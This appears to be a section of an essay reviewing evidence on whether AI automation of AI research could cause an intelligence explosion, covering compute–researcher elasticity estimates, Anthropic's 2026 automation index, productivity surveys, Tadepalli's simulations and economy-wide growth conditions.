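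| Elasticity | Research output with 10 times the researchers | Research output with 1,000 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 330 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0 | No change | No change |

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They got 2.58 by looking at how much compute each company used per employee as compute became cheaper relative to wages. When they replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of the largest training runs, they got −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

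These opposite results come from the same data. Each FLOP became much cheaper, and companies bought far more of them per employee, which suggests that compute can substitute for researchers. But the largest training runs grew so quickly that an experiment close to their size became more expensive relative to a researcher's pay. Companies paid for such experiments anyway, which suggests that extra researchers could not replace them.

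If the elasticity is 2.58, software progress can explode as long as r is above 1. If the elasticity is below 1, progress can explode only if each improvement makes the next one so much easier to find that progress would accelerate with a fixed number of human researchers. Whitfill and Wu consider that condition fairly implausible.

The data can't show which result is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, because they had a figure only for OpenAI in 2024. This means the number of large experiments a company could run never changes in their data, so they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong. An error in the ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody outside these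 companies knows whether it did.

The higher estimate is also uncertain. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the threshold, when they calculated the price of compute differently. They describe their results as qualitatively similar in all their checks, but the difference between 2.58 and 0.89 is crucial to the question of an explosion.

Resolving the disagreement requires knowing whether a useful test needs a fixed amount of compute or a fixed share of the compute used in the final run. Training more pairs of small and large models would probably help answer this more than better data on wages and chip prices would.

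### How much AI sped up research in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads. The company divided the work into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far each was automated (Tadepalli, 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*). Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Outsiders can't check the ratings because Anthropic used its own models to make them and published only the totals.

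Claude can lead a quarter of the work without making research much faster. If that quarter took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the speed this way would mean eliminating half the work. The 1.35 figure fits Anthropic's finding that its progress had not shown a sustained twofold acceleration. The actual speedup could be larger, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or smaller, because people have to check its work.

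Other measures suggest larger effects. In a survey cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, though the paper calls that estimate very likely too high. In METR's broader survey of technical workers, the estimates were 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's engineers also merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code doesn't always mean more progress.

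They used it to test whether AI progress had become self-sustaining, meaning that it would keep accelerating without more compute or human researchers. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Doubling efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. If r is 1, the next doubling takes twice as much research, so it will come as quickly as the last only if those 4.5 points roughly double research productivity, or about 15% per point.

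The actual figure appears to be below 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no clear benefit. If staff productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, it rose by 9% per point, whereas a 15% gain per point would have required more than a ninefold increase. Total research output probably rose less than staff productivity, because research also depends on experiment compute. But the gain per point has probably been rising, so the paper doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

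This comparison depends heavily on the assumed rate of efficiency growth. The economists assume that efficiency and research effort both triple each year. If efficiency grows tenfold each year, as Ho estimates, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, and the 9% estimate exceeds it. But if productivity doubled over the 16 points, the gain is about 4% per point, which is below the threshold at either growth rate.

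Tadepalli's paper, published on 27 October, uses a different model, in which AI systems gradually take over more research tasks. For an explosion to happen, the share of tasks AI systems can do must grow fast enough that the remaining human work doesn't hold up progress. The compute they need for each task must also fall fast enough that a fixed supply of chips isn't spread too thinly.

He finds that the range of tasks AI can do is probably growing fast enough. Efficiency is closer to the threshold, because it grows about 2.5-fold a year while research staff at the leading companies grow about 2.4-fold. This gives returns of 1.07 (range 0.45 to 2.52). Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations, but he says this is not the probability of an explosion. The rate of efficiency growth accounted for 45% of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs combined. An explosion occurred in 85%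 of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency growth and in none of the slowest fifth.

Efficiency in this model mainly means how efficiently AI systems run, not how efficiently they are trained. Some of these gains don't have to wait for a new training run, because a developer can often make an existing model cheaper to run within days or weeks. However, Tadepalli leaves out limits on compute for training and experiments. If those limits are as tight as Whitfill and Wu's lower estimate implies, explosions would be rarer than his simulations suggest.

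### Fast inside a company, slow outside it

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations need time to reorganise and have good reason to be careful where mistakes could hurt people. They also think that developers need experience with real use to make AI reliable, as self-driving car companies did, so a better model in a laboratory may take years to become a useful product.

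The *AI 2027* scenario, published the same year by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes much faster progress. In it, a leading AI company uses its models to speed up its own research, at first keeps the strongest ones for internal use, and reaches superintelligence within months of automating most of that research.

Much of this disagreement is about different kinds of diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly discuss how AI spreads through the economy, while the early part of *AI 2027* depends on how quickly one company can use its own improvements. Slow electrification is therefore weak evidence about research inside OpenAI, and studying that research would not help much in predicting when a hospital will reorganise its work.

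*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and *AI 2027* still disagree about whether fast progress inside a company would produce AI that is useful outside it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* separates the narrow abilities that help to improve algorithms from the broad ones most of the economy needs. AI systems can practise improving an algorithm with quick, automatic feedback, but it is much harder to check whether they have managed a business well. The paper considers an acceleration limited to narrow abilities more likely in the near term. *AI 2027* predicts that superintelligent systems will overcome most of the remaining obstacles, even in the physical world, by directing the construction of factories and robots.

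So far, the wider economy has changed slowly. In a survey of over 5,000 executives that the same paper cites, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. These results support Narayanan and Kapoor on the speed of adoption, but can't rule out an explosion inside a company, because the executives were describing the AI systems they already had.

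Slow adoption could still hold back the leading developers by limiting the revenue they have to spend on chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, include this connection in a model of the whole economy. By their rough estimates, growth explodes if

0.5a + y + s + 5h > 1

Each letter is the share of work AI has taken over in one area: a in general research, y in producing goods and services, s in software research and h in hardware research. Fully automating software research alone brings the total to 1, which is the threshold. Automating a fifth of hardware research has the same effect, because hardware research has historically produced much larger gains for the same growth in effort.

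The condition shows whether growth would eventually explode, but not how soon. Developers can start using better software in their next training run, or sooner. A better chip design has to be manufactured first, which can take years if that requires a new factory.
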